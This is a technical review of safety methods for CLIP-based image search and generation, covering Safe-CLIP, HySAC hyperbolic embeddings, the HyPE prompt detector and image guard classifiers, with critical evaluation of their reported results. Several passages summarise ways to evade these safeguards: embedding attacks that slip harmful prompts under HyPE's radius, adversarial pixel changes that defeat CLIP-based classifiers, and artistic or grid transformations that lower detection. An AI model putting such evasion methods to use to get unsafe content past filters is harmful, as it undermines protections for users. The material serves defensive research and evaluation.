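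The weights on the losses set the balance between safety and quality. With heavy weights on preservation, 18.9% of the ViSUv2 caption searches returned something harmful first, and FID was 15.1. With heavy weights on redirection, the figures were 1.5% and 19.6. The released settings fall in between, at 3.5% and 17.8. With these settings, ShieldCLIP produces slightly worse pictures from harmless prompts than Safe-CLIP, whose FID was 15.7, but far fewer unsafe pictures. Poppi and colleagues do not claim that the method guarantees safety. They show failures in which harmful elements remain visible, typically because the unsafe part of the prompt is also the main subject of the scene.

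### Editing weights without retraining

Some researchers try to avoid fine-tuning. Moreno D'Incà and colleagues proposed Unsafe Weights Manipulation in 2025, which finds the weights that matter most for unsafe content and changes them directly. Yousaf and colleagues call it efficient but say that it improves safety only a little and does not transfer well between tasks. However, they are promoting a competing method and leave this one out of their main comparisons, so their verdict needs independent support. A proposal from March 2026 removes singular vectors instead. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple components, $W=\sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$, where $v_k$ is a direction in the layer's input, $u_k$ is a direction in its output and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the link between them. Deleting a component stops the layer from responding to that input direction. This edit needs no safe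 counterparts or training run, but the layer also stops responding to that direction in harmless inputs, and there are no preservation losses to repair the damage.

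## The case for giving unsafe concepts a region of their own

With redirection, a photo service returns the same result to everyone who types the stabbing caption. But the service may need to warn that the query is unsafe, show the public a harmless substitute, and show a moderator the actual matches. In their 2025 paper on HySAC (Hyperbolic Safety-Aware CLIP), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, Poppi and colleagues argue that one model can support all three responses if its embeddings record which content is unsafe, and that unlearning destroys that record.

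They also argue that giving unsafe content its own region keeps a model's faults visible. Suppose CLIP has come to treat photographs of breastfeeding as pornography. A developer can look in the unsafe region, find the photographs and correct the training data. If redirection has moved them next to pictures of something else, the developer may never notice. The argument is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment in which anyone found a fault like this.

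Operators would decide what to show, following local law or their own rules. However, HySAC learns what counts as unsafe from ViSU, so operators can choose which region to search but have to retrain the model to change what belongs in it.

### Using distance as well as direction

CLIP compares embeddings by the angle between them and ignores their length, while HySAC uses both. In HySAC, items about similar scenes should lie in similar directions from the origin, with unsafe items farther out than safe ones. A program can then use an item's distance from the origin to judge whether it is unsafe, and can change a query's distance without changing its direction.

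HySAC gives unsafe concepts their own region in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows much faster with distance from the centre than it does on a flat plane. A circle of radius $r$ has a circumference of $2\pi r$ on a flat plane and $2\pi\sinh r$ in a hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, which grows almost exponentially. At radius 1 the hyperbolic circumference is only slightly larger (7.4 against 6.3), but at radius 5 it is 466 against 31.

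Hyperbolic space suits data shaped like a tree. If every branch splits in two, the number of tips doubles at each level, and a flat page soon runs out of room. The circumference of a hyperbolic disc grows with its radius at a similar pace, so the tips still fit. Researchers therefore use hyperbolic embeddings for hierarchies, with general concepts such as "animal" near the origin and specific ones such as "poodle" farther out.

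To calculate in this space, HySAC uses the Lorentz model. It represents each point $p$ by an ordinary list of numbers $\tilde p$ (the spatial part) and one extra number, $p_0=\sqrt{1/\kappa+\|\tilde p\|^2}$. The positive number $\kappa$ says how strongly the space curves, and training adjusts it. The distance between two points is

$$d(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}\cosh^{-1}\big(\kappa\,(p_0q_0-\tilde p\cdot\tilde q)\big)$$

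HySAC starts from CLIP's two encoders. It multiplies each encoder's output by a learned scale, one for images and one for text, and then applies the exponential map, a function that maps points from flat space to curved space. The output keeps its direction, and its scaled length becomes its distance from the origin.

### Ordering content from the origin outwards

Training aims for this order, starting nearest the origin:

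$$\text{safe text}\;\to\;\text{safe image}\;\to\;\text{unsafe text}\;\to\;\text{unsafe image}$$

For the pancake quadruplet, the pancake caption should be innermost, followed by the pancake photo, the stabbing caption and the synthetic picture of the stabbing.

Text comes before images because a caption is more general than a picture. The caption "a dog on a path", for example, fits thousands of photographs. Earlier hyperbolic models already put text before images. Poppi and colleagues also put safe items before unsafe ones, because they treat unsafe items as specific cases of their safe counterparts.

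HySAC treats each unsafe item as a special case of its safe counterpart. This is reasonable when a handgun has been added beside a vase of flowers, but not when a boy stabbing his mother is paired with a pancake breakfast. HySAC trains on the same loosely matched ViSU pairs that Yousaf and colleagues criticised in their work on SafeR-CLIP, so many of its unsafe items will not be special cases of their safe counterparts. The method may still work, because it only needs unsafe items to lie farther out than safe ones, whatever the reason.

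### Entailment cones

To impose the order, HySAC gives each item a cone that opens away from the origin, with the item at its tip. An item's special cases should fall inside its cone. The angle between the cone's axis and its side is

$$\omega(q)=\sin^{-1}\left(\frac{2K}{\sqrt{\kappa}\,\|\tilde q\|}\right)$$

with $K$ fixed at 0.1. Take $\kappa=1$. An item whose spatial part has length 0.3 gets a half-angle of $\sin^{-1}(0.2/0.3)$, or about 42 degrees. At length 0.5 the half-angle is about 24 degrees. General items near the origin therefore have wide cones with room for many special cases, and specific items have narrow ones. At length 0.2 the half-angle reaches 90 degrees, and closer in the formula has no solution.

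The training loss penalises an item $y$ that lies outside the cone of $x$. Draw a line from the origin through $x$ and onwards, and another from $x$ to $y$. With $\phi(y,x)$ for the angle between them at $x$, the penalty is

$$E(y,x)=\max\big(0,\;\phi(y,x)-\eta\,\omega(x)\big)$$

where $\eta$ widens or narrows all the cones and is 1 in the final model. Suppose the pancake photo lies at an angle of 60 degrees from its caption. If the caption's spatial length is 0.3, the photo is 18 degrees outside the cone, and the penalty is 0.32 (in radians). At length 0.5 it is 36 degrees outside, and the penalty doubles to 0.64.

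Being inside a cone also settles the question of distance. When $\phi$ is less than 90 degrees, the line to $y$ leads outwards, so $y$ must be farther from the origin than $x$. Three penalties in a row are enough for the whole order. With $t$, $v$, $t^\star$ and $v^\star$ now standing for the hyperbolic embeddings of the safe caption, safe photo, unsafe caption and unsafe image:

$$L_{\text{ent}}=E(v,t)+E(t^\star,v)+E(v^\star,t^\star)$$

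The middle term is the safety entailment, which puts the stabbing caption inside the pancake photo's cone.

### Keeping related items together

Cones alone would not make the model any good at search, so HySAC also has a contrastive loss. It works much like CLIP's, with negative distance in place of cosine similarity:

$$H(x,y)=-\sum_i\log\frac{e^{-d(x_i,y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-d(x_i,y_k)/\tau}}$$

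$$L_{\text{con}}=H(v,t)+H(v^\star,t^\star)+H(v,t^\star)+H(v^\star,t)$$

The first two terms match each caption with its own picture, whether the pair is safe or unsafe. The last two match safe items with unsafe ones, so they pull the stabbing caption towards the pancake photo, as Safe-CLIP's redirection does. HySAC is therefore closer to redirection than the contrast between awareness and unlearning suggests. It also pulls the stabbing caption and the stabbing picture together, and it relies on distance from the origin to keep the safe and unsafe halves of a quadruplet apart.

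Training minimises the sum of $L_{\text{con}}$ and $L_{\text{ent}}$. Unlike Safe-CLIP's losses, neither compares the new embeddings with those of a frozen CLIP, so nothing in the loss keeps harmless inputs at their original positions. This matters for anyone who wants to use the encoder in an existing generator.

Fine-tuning took 15 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. HySAC took roughly three times as long to train as Safe-CLIP, because it needed about 20 passes through the data at 37 minutes each, while Safe-CLIP needed about 10 at 24 minutes each.

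Poppi and colleagues plotted how far each kind of item in ViSU lies from the origin. For HySAC, the distances formed four distinct peaks in the intended order. CLIP and Safe-CLIP showed no such separation. MERU, an earlier hyperbolic model, separated text from images but not safe content from unsafe.

### Moving a query before searching

HySAC's encoders still place the stabbing caption near the stabbing picture. The system gets a harmless result by moving the query towards the origin first, a step called traversal. It changes the query's distance from the origin $r$ and keeps its direction:

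$$q^{\text{new}}=r+b_X\,\frac{q-r}{\|q-r\|}$$

The boundary $b_X$ depends on what the operator wants to retrieve. HySAC has one boundary for each of the four kinds of content, based on that kind's average distance from the origin and corrected for curvature. A search for harmless pictures uses a boundary for safe content, while a moderator's search moves the query in the unsafe direction.

Suppose the stabbing caption starts at distance 0.60 from the origin. The stabbing picture lies at 0.65, in a direction 20 degrees away from the caption's, and the pancake photo lies at 0.45, 25 degrees away. All these numbers are invented, with $\kappa=1$. Moving the query in to 0.40 reverses the ranking:

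| Query's distance from the origin | Distance to stabbing picture | Distance to pancake photo | First result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (before traversal) | 0.24 | 0.28 | stabbing picture |
| 0.40 (after traversal) | 0.31 | 0.20 | pancake photo |

The traversal setting supplies the information, missing from the query itself, about which list to produce.

Poppi and colleagues also moved queries towards the origin in small steps and recorded the nearest caption at each step. For unsafe images, the captions changed from unsafe to safe and stayed roughly on topic, while for harmless photos they became more general. Distance from the origin therefore reflects both how unsafe and how detailed an item is, so a long, detailed and harmless caption might end up in the unsafe region, and a short, crude one might stay near the origin.

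### The search results and the ablations

HySAC retrieved the safe counterpart in 30.5% of searches with unsafe captions and 42.1% of those with unsafe images, far more often than Safe-CLIP. The table also includes several variants that Poppi and colleagues trained to test which parts of the method mattered. All the figures are R@1 on ViSU, and the last two columns give the unsafe-to-safe results.

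| Model | Safe caption, safe images only | Unsafe caption | Unsafe image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 45.9% | 8.0% | 19.1% |
| HySAC | 49.8% | 30.5% | 42.1% |
| HySAC without safety entailment | 51.0% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| HySAC without any entailment | 52.3% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| HySAC in flat (Euclidean) space | 32.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Safe-CLIP in hyperbolic space | 46.9% | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| CLIP fine-tuned with MERU's losses | 50.0% | 2.3% | 5.7% |

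Hyperbolic space helps when training also places unsafe content outside safe content, but not by itself. Without this safety entailment, the gain disappears entirely, though harmless search improves slightly. Safe-CLIP's losses work less well in hyperbolic space than in flat space, and MERU's losses, which order only text and images, leave the scores near those of the original CLIP.

Poppi and colleagues conclude from the Euclidean version's failure that the hyperbolic geometry is needed as well. It isn't a clean comparison, however.

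The team kept $K$ at 0.1 in both models, but the Euclidean cone formula has $K$ where the hyperbolic one has $2K$, so at length 0.5 the Euclidean cone has a half-angle of about 12 degrees instead of 24. When they halved the hyperbolic model's cones by setting $\eta$ to 0.5, its scores also collapsed, to 7.8% for captions and 4.9% for images. Narrow cones may therefore explain much of the Euclidean model's failure. Its score of 0.0% for images, below the original CLIP's 4.6%, also looks more like the result of a failed training run than a fair test of Euclidean space.

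Changing the cone width in the other direction also hurt performance. With $\eta$ at 1.25, the caption score fell to 20.1% and the image score to 3.6%. Anyone who trains HySAC on different data will probably need to tune $\eta$ again.

HySAC does better than Safe-CLIP on general ability. Its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, is 93.6%, compared with 95.6% for the original CLIP and 88.9% for Safe-CLIP.

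### How much comes from moving the query

Safe-CLIP searches for the harmless photo using the unsafe query unchanged, whereas HySAC's system first moves the query towards the safe region, a step called traversal. The comparison between 8.0% and 30.5% therefore mixes a difference in training with a difference in search method, and Poppi and colleagues give no result for HySAC without traversal.

The variant without entailment ranked the safe counterpart first for only 4.1% of unsafe captions but placed it in the top ten for 49.0%. For unsafe images, the figures were 5.5% and 64.5%. The full model placed it in the top ten more often, for 62.8% of captions and 73.3% of images, but the difference is far smaller than for first place. This suggests that the contrastive loss already brings the safe counterpart close to the top, probably just behind the unsafe match, and that the rest of the method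 mostly ranks it above that match.

Traversal is the obvious way to do this. Training pulls the stabbing caption towards the stabbing picture, so without traversal the picture would usually come first. HySAC's unsafe-to-unsafe score also suggests that traversal matters. With the query moved outwards, an unsafe caption's own unsafe match came first in 81.1% of searches. Added to 30.5%, that exceeds 100%, which is impossible with a single ranking because only one result can come first. Most of the gain at R@1 therefore probably comes from moving the query, though training arranged the space so that the move works.

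A fairer test would give the other models the same help. For instance, a developer could compute the average difference between the original CLIP's embeddings of safe and unsafe captions and add it to the embedding of each unsafe query. If that worked nearly as well, there would be little reason to retrain in hyperbolic space.

SafeR-CLIP has also narrowed the gap without traversal. It comes close to HySAC for unsafe captions (27.9%), though not for unsafe images.

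### Safe results and relevant results

In tests with real unsafe images, HySAC's advantage over Safe-CLIP depends on the type of query. Poppi and colleagues ran the same kind of search as the Safe-CLIP study, using unsafe captions from ViSU as queries and adding unsafe images from three sources to the library. When those images came from NudeNet's data, HySAC returned a safe image first in 96.2% of searches, compared with 92.6% for Safe-CLIP. With SMID, the database of morally negative scenes, HySAC did slightly worse than Safe-CLIP (80.1% against 83.4%). In the reverse test, with unsafe images as queries, HySAC was well ahead on all three sources. On SMID, it returned a safe caption first 97.9% of the time, compared with 65.6% for Safe-CLIP.

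These tests don't measure whether the results were relevant to the query. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that moving towards safety can affect relevance, and that they had no real unsafe images with matching safe alternatives to test this with. The gap is serious for traversal in particular, because captions become more general towards the origin, and a bland result suits almost any query and would always count as safe.

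In the ShieldCLIP paper, Poppi and colleagues compared HySAC with the redirection methods. For unsafe captions from ViSU, HySAC's first result was harmful in 18.7% of searches, which was better than Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP and close to ShieldCLIP (14.4%). On the newer ViSUv2 captions, it was harmful in 32.1%, which was worse than SafeR-CLIP and much worse than ShieldCLIP (3.5%). HySAC had trained only on ViSU, so some of its ability to separate safe from unsafe seems specific to that dataset. But SafeR-CLIP had also trained only on ViSU, and it generalised better.

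If the two papers used the same traversal settings, about 81% of HySAC's first results for ViSU captions were harmless, but only 30.5% were the designated photo. About half of these searches would then have returned a different harmless picture, and neither paper measured how relevant those pictures were.

### Fitting hyperbolic embeddings into a generator

HySAC, which is hyperbolic, can do search and zero-shot classification, so Yousaf and colleagues are too sweeping when they call hyperbolic approaches "currently incompatible with downstream applications". Their objection has more force for image generators. Stable Diffusion, for example, was trained on the original CLIP's embeddings, which have no meaningful distance from an origin.

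Poppi and colleagues largely concede this in the HySAC paper. They describe a link with Stable Diffusion as future work and expect it to require adapting the U-Net, the network that removes the noise, to hyperbolic embeddings. The system could then apply traversal to the prompt and steer the picture towards safe content.

Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, nevertheless ran HySAC's text encoder with Stable Diffusion v1.4. This is possible because the generator uses the encoder's output for each word fragment, before the exponential map into hyperbolic space is applied. The images are therefore generated from ordinary Euclidean vectors. Traversal happens later, so it would not affect them.

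To check the fit, Maljkovic and colleagues compared the encoders using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs, with 1 meaning identically. Compared with the original CLIP, HySAC scored 0.91 and Safe-CLIP scored 0.98. These averages include the filler that Stable Diffusion adds to short prompts. On the fragments that carry the prompt's words, the gap was larger, with HySAC at 0.78 and Safe-CLIP at 0.99. This is expected, because only Safe-CLIP's training keeps harmless inputs where the original CLIP placed them. Maljkovic and colleagues consider HySAC close enough to use, but they did not test how it affects picture quality. Their result shows that the encoder can run in a generator, but not how well it works there or whether the safe and unsafe regions are useful.

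### Detecting harmful prompts with one number

Maljkovic and colleagues mainly use HySAC for a different purpose, detecting harmful prompts. Their detector, HyPE (Hyperbolic Prompt Espial), checks a prompt before it reaches a generator or search engine. It uses HySAC's text encoder unchanged and learns a single number, the radius $R$ of a ball around the origin. HyPE flags prompts outside the ball as harmful and lets the rest through.

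Training uses only harmless captions from ViSU and minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}R^2+\frac{1}{n\nu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;d(p_i,\mathbf{0})-R\big)$$

The first term shrinks the ball, and the second penalises each of the $n$ harmless prompts $p_i$ that falls outside it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the two terms balance when the share of harmless prompts outside the ball equals $\nu R$. Maljkovic and colleagues set $\nu$ to 0.0325, so if $R$ were 0.5, HyPE would wrongly flag about 1.6% of the training captions. A larger $\nu$ gives a smaller ball, which catches more harmful prompts but also flags more harmless ones.

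HyPE was compared with five existing detectors. In the table, recall is the share of harmful prompts that HyPE flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| Test prompts | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSU, 5,000 safe-unsafe pairs | 98% | 98% | 0.98 |
| MMA, 905 pairs | 92% | 98% | 0.95 |
| SneakyPrompt, 182 pairs | 93% | 68% | 0.78 |
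| MMA, disguised by an attack | 93% | 98% | 0.96 |
| ViSU, disguised by an attack | 67% | 97% | 0.80 |

Among the other methods, the best F1 was 0.75 on ViSU and 0.92 on MMA, and one tied with HyPE on SneakyPrompt. HyPE also let through 99% of 30,000 harmless COCO captions and flagged 99% of the prompts in NSFW56K, a set of machine-written descriptions of explicit images. Its F1 was 0.81 on ViSU captions translated into each of Spanish, French and Italian.

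Maljkovic and colleagues emphasise that HyPE trains on harmless prompts alone. This applies only to its radius, because the HySAC encoder it uses had already learned from 165,000 unsafe ViSU captions to push such content outwards. The ViSU results therefore come from data similar to the encoder's training data, and so do the COCO results, since ViSU's safe captions come from COCO.

HyPE does less well on unfamiliar prompts. It caught only 66% of 340 sexual and violent prompts selected from I2P. On SneakyPrompt, its 68% precision on balanced pairs means that it flagged about 44% of the harmless prompts. The harmless prompts include some borderline ones, such as one about a woman in red lingerie dancing with a man. A service that used HyPE would probably block many such requests.

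An attacker who knows the encoder and the radius can get past HyPE. Maljkovic and colleagues built an attack that searches for a prompt whose embedding points in nearly the same direction as a harmful prompt's but lies inside the ball. As they gave more weight to staying inside, HyPE's recall fell from 99% to 35% and finally to 12%. They argue that the attack succeeds only by removing most of the harm from the prompt, and their examples of generated pictures support this. But they did not measure how harmful the pictures were at each setting, so it is unclear how much harm gets through at the middle settings.

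### Rewriting the offending words

Blocking a prompt frustrates someone who used one bad word in an otherwise harmless request. The companion program, HyPS (Hyperbolic Prompt Sanitization), edits the prompts that HyPE flags. It uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each word fragment contributed to the detector's output, then adds up the fragments' contributions to score each word.

Maljkovic and colleagues tried three ways of dealing with the words that scored highest:

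- HyPS deletes them.
- HyPS replaces each with its antonym from the Merriam-Webster thesaurus, and deletes it if there is none.
- HyPS uses the antonym if there is one, and otherwise asks a language model, Qwen3-14B, for a safe replacement.

The thesaurus replaces "naked" with "clothed". The language model helps with words that are harmful only in context. For example, its instructions suggest replacing "head" with "fruit" in "a bird eating a head".

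Of the prompts HyPE had flagged, it passed 85% after deletion and 65% after rewriting with the language model. The rewritten prompts stayed close to the originals in meaning, with an average CLIP cosine similarity of 0.87. Since HyPE both selected the words and classified the results, these rates are weak evidence that the prompts had become harmless.

The search experiment is a better test. The team searched with the original CLIP, using 3,702 unsafe captions from UnsafeBench, a collection of safe and unsafe images. The first result was never safe with the unedited captions. After editing, it was safe in about 49% of searches with all three methods, so rewriting with a language model made the results no safer than deleting the words did. The other searches still returned an unsafe result first, perhaps because the remaining words described the same scene.

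### Finding the regions in an existing space

A developer may not need hyperbolic training to get separate regions. *SafeRedir* (2026) describes a method that treats safe and unsafe prompts as two regions, with a boundary between them, in the embedding space an image generator already uses. While the generator is making a picture, one component checks whether it is heading towards unsafe content. If it is, another shifts the prompt's embedding towards the safe region, adjusting individual word fragments. The method doesn't change the weights of the text encoder or the generator.

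This resembles HySAC's traversal but avoids the problem of incompatible embeddings. It depends on how well an ordinary encoder already separates safe from unsafe prompts. Maljkovic and colleagues provide some evidence on this from the five nearest neighbours of each of 23,172 safe and unsafe prompts, mostly from ViSU. In the original CLIP, 78% of the neighbours had the same label as the prompt, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so OpenAI's released weights already partly separate the two. HySAC's training raises the figure to 91%.

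## The case for a separate classifier beside an unmodified model

The released CLIP already partly separates safe prompts from unsafe ones, so a developer can leave the encoder unchanged and train a separate guard classifier to tell them apart.

Supporters of this approach separate recognising unsafe content from deciding who may see it. In a photo library, CLIP finds the pictures that best match a query, the guard labels each picture, and a few lines of ordinary code select which ones to show. If someone types the stabbing caption, the code leaves out the flagged pictures for a member of the public but keeps them for a moderator.

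Adding a separate classifier leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, so it avoids the loss of zero-shot accuracy seen with Safe-CLIP. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), which describes a safety system for image generators, adds a practical reason for freezing CLIP: fine-tuning it takes a lot of computing power and memory, and the result is hard to fit into existing systems.

A guard is also easier to update when rules change. A photo service that expands into a country where cannabis is legal may want to stop flagging pictures of it. The service could do this by changing only the guard. With Safe-CLIP or HySAC, it would need new training data and another round of fine-tuning, and would then have to recompute every stored embedding.

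A guard's mistakes are also easy to inspect, because it gives each picture a label that a person can check. Developers can measure the guard's error rates and CLIP's search scores separately.

### Small classifiers on CLIP's embeddings

The guards that need the least computation reuse the embeddings that CLIP already produces. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduces one called Q16. The name refers to Question 16 in a standard form for documenting datasets, which asks whether any of the data might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety.

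Q16 starts as zero-shot classification with two sentences, "This image is about something positive" and the same sentence with "negative". Schramowski and colleagues found that handwritten sentences like these weren't good enough, so they used gradient descent to adjust the two sentence embeddings, $z_+$ and $z_-$, until they separated a set of labelled photographs. With $\mathcal{V}_0$ for CLIP's frozen image encoder, the probability that picture $x$ is inappropriate is

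$$P(x)=\frac{e^{\cos(\mathcal{V}_0(x),\,z_-)}}{e^{\cos(\mathcal{V}_0(x),\,z_-)}+e^{\cos(\mathcal{V}_0(x),\,z_+)}}$$

Training changes only these two lists of numbers, so it needs very little data. Accuracy was above 90% with 60 labelled photographs from SMID and reached 96.3% with the full training set.

That figure is inflated because Schramowski and colleagues left out the hard cases. Volunteers rated SMID's 2,941 photographs on a moral scale. The team used the 962 with low ratings and the 712 with high ones, and dropped the 1,267 in between, although a real photo library contains many pictures like these.

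Schramowski and colleagues also ran Q16 over ImageNet, and it flagged 40,501 of about 1.3 million pictures. Gas masks, guillotines and revolvers were the most common, and there were hundreds of ticks and spiders. But Q16 also flagged a bathtub stained with blood, a person murdered with a screwdriver, and misogynistic pictures that an earlier survey by hand had missed. People can see from the list both what the classifier catches and where it flags too much. HySAC's developers argued for this kind of inspection but did not try it. Schramowski and colleagues advise people to review the flagged pictures rather than delete them automatically, partly because Q16 may mainly reflect the moral views of the 2,716 people who rated SMID.

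Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker uses a fixed list of concepts instead of learned embeddings. It embeds each finished picture with CLIP and compares the result with the text embeddings $c_k$ of 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude" and "sex". It blocks the picture if

$$\cos(\mathcal{V}_0(x),c_k)>\theta_k\quad\text{for at least one }k$$

where $\theta_k$ is a threshold set in advance for each concept. One of the older classifiers that Poppi and colleagues compared with HySAC works in much the same way, with 17 concepts. A developer can change such a list in minutes, but the checker can only catch what is close to something on it. *Disciplined Diffusion* tries to make the comparison less brittle for prompts. It passes CLIP's text embedding through a small extra network and compares the result with whole sets of harmful and harmless concepts, rather than with one concept at a time.

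LAION trained a small neural network that takes a CLIP image embedding and returns a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). To get training images, the team searched an earlier collection for images that CLIP placed close to keywords for five classes: neutral, drawing, porn, hentai and sexy (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, *LAION-5B*, 2022). This was quick, but because the team used CLIP to select the training examples, the classifier may have inherited some of CLIP's mistakes.

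LAION reported 96.1% accuracy on 3,000 hand-labelled pictures, but the network looks only at images. *Into the LAIONs Den* (Birhane et al., 2023) compared the network's scores with a text classifier's scores for the accompanying captions, and concluded that filtering by image alone leaves hateful content in the dataset. ShieldCLIP's mixed pairs pose the same problem, since a harmless picture can come with a harmful caption.

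### Models that apply a written policy

The training labels for Q16 and LAION's classifier implicitly define "unsafe", so an operator who disagrees with the definition has to collect new labels. A vision-language model that reads instructions can take the definition as text instead. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned LLaVA models to do this.

The operator writes a policy. LlavaGuard's default policy has nine categories, including violence, nudity, self-harm, animal cruelty, and weapons or substance abuse. Each category lists what pictures should not show and what they may show, so a policy can ban nudity in general but allow it in medical pictures. LlavaGuard receives the policy and a picture, and writes a short record with a rating (safe or unsafe), the category that fits best, and a rationale in plain language. A program acts on the rating, and a moderator can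 read the rationale. To permit cannabis, the operator moves one line from the list of banned content to the list of allowed content.

Before fine-tuning, the underlying model largely ignored the policy, so Helff and colleagues added training examples they call policy exceptions. They took a picture labelled unsafe, declared the relevant category allowed, and changed the label to safe. A picture of a handgun, for example, appears twice, labelled unsafe under the default policy and safe under a policy that permits weapons. In other examples they declared up to three unrelated categories allowed and kept the label unsafe. Without these other examples, the model could have learned to label any picture safe whenever the policy contained an exemption.

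To measure how well a guard follows such changes, they combine its balanced accuracy (Acc) with the share of policy exceptions it gets right (PER):

$$\text{PES}=\frac{2\times\text{PER}\times\text{Acc}}{\text{PER}+\text{Acc}}$$

A guard with 90% accuracy that gets only 10% of the exceptions right scores 0.18, so ignoring the policy lowers the score sharply. Helff and colleagues report that LlavaGuard was more accurate than general models and rival guards and better at following changed policies, but they wrote the policy and labelled the test pictures themselves.

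LlavaGuard's dataset has only 5,466 examples. People supplied the ratings and categories, and a model that had been told the right answer wrote the rationales. LlavaGuard therefore learned to produce a plausible explanation for a given rating. A moderator can use the explanation to see which part of the picture might matter, but it doesn't show how LlavaGuard reached its decision.

In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) describe a related guard from Meta, trained for conversations about pictures. It judges either a user's image and question together or the model's written reply. They report strong results on Meta's internal benchmarks, but Helff and colleagues object that a guard for conversations is not good enough at moderating pictures on their own. Meta released a successor, Llama Guard 4, in April 2025. Google's image guard, ShieldGemma 2 (2025), has four billion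 parameters, compared with 11 billion for Llama Guard 3 Vision and either 0.5 or seven billion for LlavaGuard. These three guards can't be ranked by their developers' own scores, because the categories and test sets differ.

### Real and generated pictures

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight classifiers on the same pictures. The researchers used 158 unsafe search terms to collect real images from LAION-5B and generated ones from Lexica, a public gallery of pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Two of them labelled each picture using 11 written categories, and a third settled disagreements. After discarding unclear pictures, they had 10,146, of which 4,048 were unsafe.

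The three specialists worked from the same written definitions but agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With this much disagreement, no classifier can come close to a perfect score on their labels.

The table gives F1 scores for sexual content, the category that the most classifiers cover. Q16 is missing because it does not cover it.

| Classifier | Type | Real images | Generated images |
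|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | concept list on CLIP | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| LAION's classifier | small network on CLIP | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| NudeNet | trained from scratch | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| MultiHeaded | small networks on CLIP | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| LLaVA | general vision-language model | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| InstructBLIP | general vision-language model | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4V | general vision-language model | 0.87 | 0.83 |

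LAION's classifier and NudeNet, trained only on web images, both did worse on generated pictures. MultiHeaded, trained on 800 generated pictures, did better on them. The pattern is less consistent in other categories. Q16, also trained on real photographs, fell from 0.69 to 0.61 on violence but rose from 0.63 to 0.84 on shocking content. Training data therefore matters, but generated pictures aren't always harder to classify.

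Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the generated pictures the classifiers missed were in an artistic style or combined several small images in a grid. To test this, they took real unsafe photographs that the classifiers had caught, applied an oil-painting effect of increasing strength, and rearranged them into grids. NudeNet, Q16 and LAION's classifier generally missed more as the changes grew. Only 17 of the original photographs passed a check that the content had stayed the same, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But this is better evidence than the comparison between collections, because each photograph is its own control.

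Across all categories, GPT-4V had the best F1, 0.71, while InstructBLIP scored 0.56 and LLaVA 0.55. The latter two did no better than flagging every picture, which would score about 0.57 because 40% of the pictures are unsafe. GPT-4V scored 0.61 when the prompt only asked whether the picture was safe, and 0.68 to 0.71 when the prompt included the written definitions, which supports giving a guard an explicit policy.

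Hate was the hardest category for the best classifiers. GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe pictures and missed 14.4% of the hateful ones, while Q16 wrongly flagged 16.6% and missed 30.6%. Running the two together would still have missed 58 hateful pictures that neither caught, including a tattooed swastika and a well-known antisemitic cartoon.

Qu and colleagues used their labels to compare the two designs. They trained small networks on frozen CLIP embeddings, trained pairs of sentence embeddings as in Q16, and fine-tuned LLaVA with the categories written in its prompt. On held-out pictures from UnsafeBench, the small networks scored slightly higher than LLaVA (0.86 against 0.84). On five outside datasets, the small networks averaged 0.75, the sentence embeddings 0.80 and LLaVA 0.84. A small network on CLIP may therefore be enough for an operator whose pictures resemble the training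 data, but the larger model performs better on unfamiliar ones.

LLaVA was also harder to fool. An attacker who has a classifier's weights can compute tiny pixel changes that make it misclassify a picture. Under the strongest such attack, the four small classifiers built on CLIP got almost none of the pictures right, although they had classified all of them correctly before. LLaVA still classified 71% of the real pictures correctly without fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned version classified 93% of the UnsafeBench test pictures correctly. Random noise of the same size barely affected any of the classifiers, so this difference matters only when someone is deliberately trying to evade them. But the weights of CLIP and Stable Diffusion's checker are public, so an attacker has everything the attack requires.

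GPT-4V and the other general models in this study date from 2023, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The dependence on training data probably remains, though.

### How far guards disagree

In *No Safe Dose*, a study of how unsafe training images affect image generators, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four guards over far larger collections. The table gives the share of pictures each guard flagged in 1,500,143 real photographs from the web, in 7.94 million generated pictures, and in 10,000 pictures from a generator the team had trained. Nine in ten of the prompts for the last set were attempts to elicit something unsafe.

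| Guard | Real photographs | Generated pictures | Pictures from mostly hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0.94% | 1.21% | 20.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.07% | 1.72% | 22.9% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 1.18% | 2.43% | 12.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 3.38% | 12.76% | 11.0% |

Three of the four guards flagged similar shares of the real photographs, but the guards mostly flagged different pictures. The four rates add up to 6.57%, and 6.1% of the photographs had at least one flag. If the guards had mostly flagged the same pictures, the share with at least one flag would be much closer to 3.38%, the highest of the four rates. At most about 8% of the flagged photographs can have had more than one flag, so more than nine in ten had a flag from only one guard.

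Friedrich and colleagues point out that the four guards agree more closely on real photographs than on generated ones. This is true of the share that all four pass, which is 93.9% for the real photographs, but most photographs are plainly harmless and so easy to agree on.

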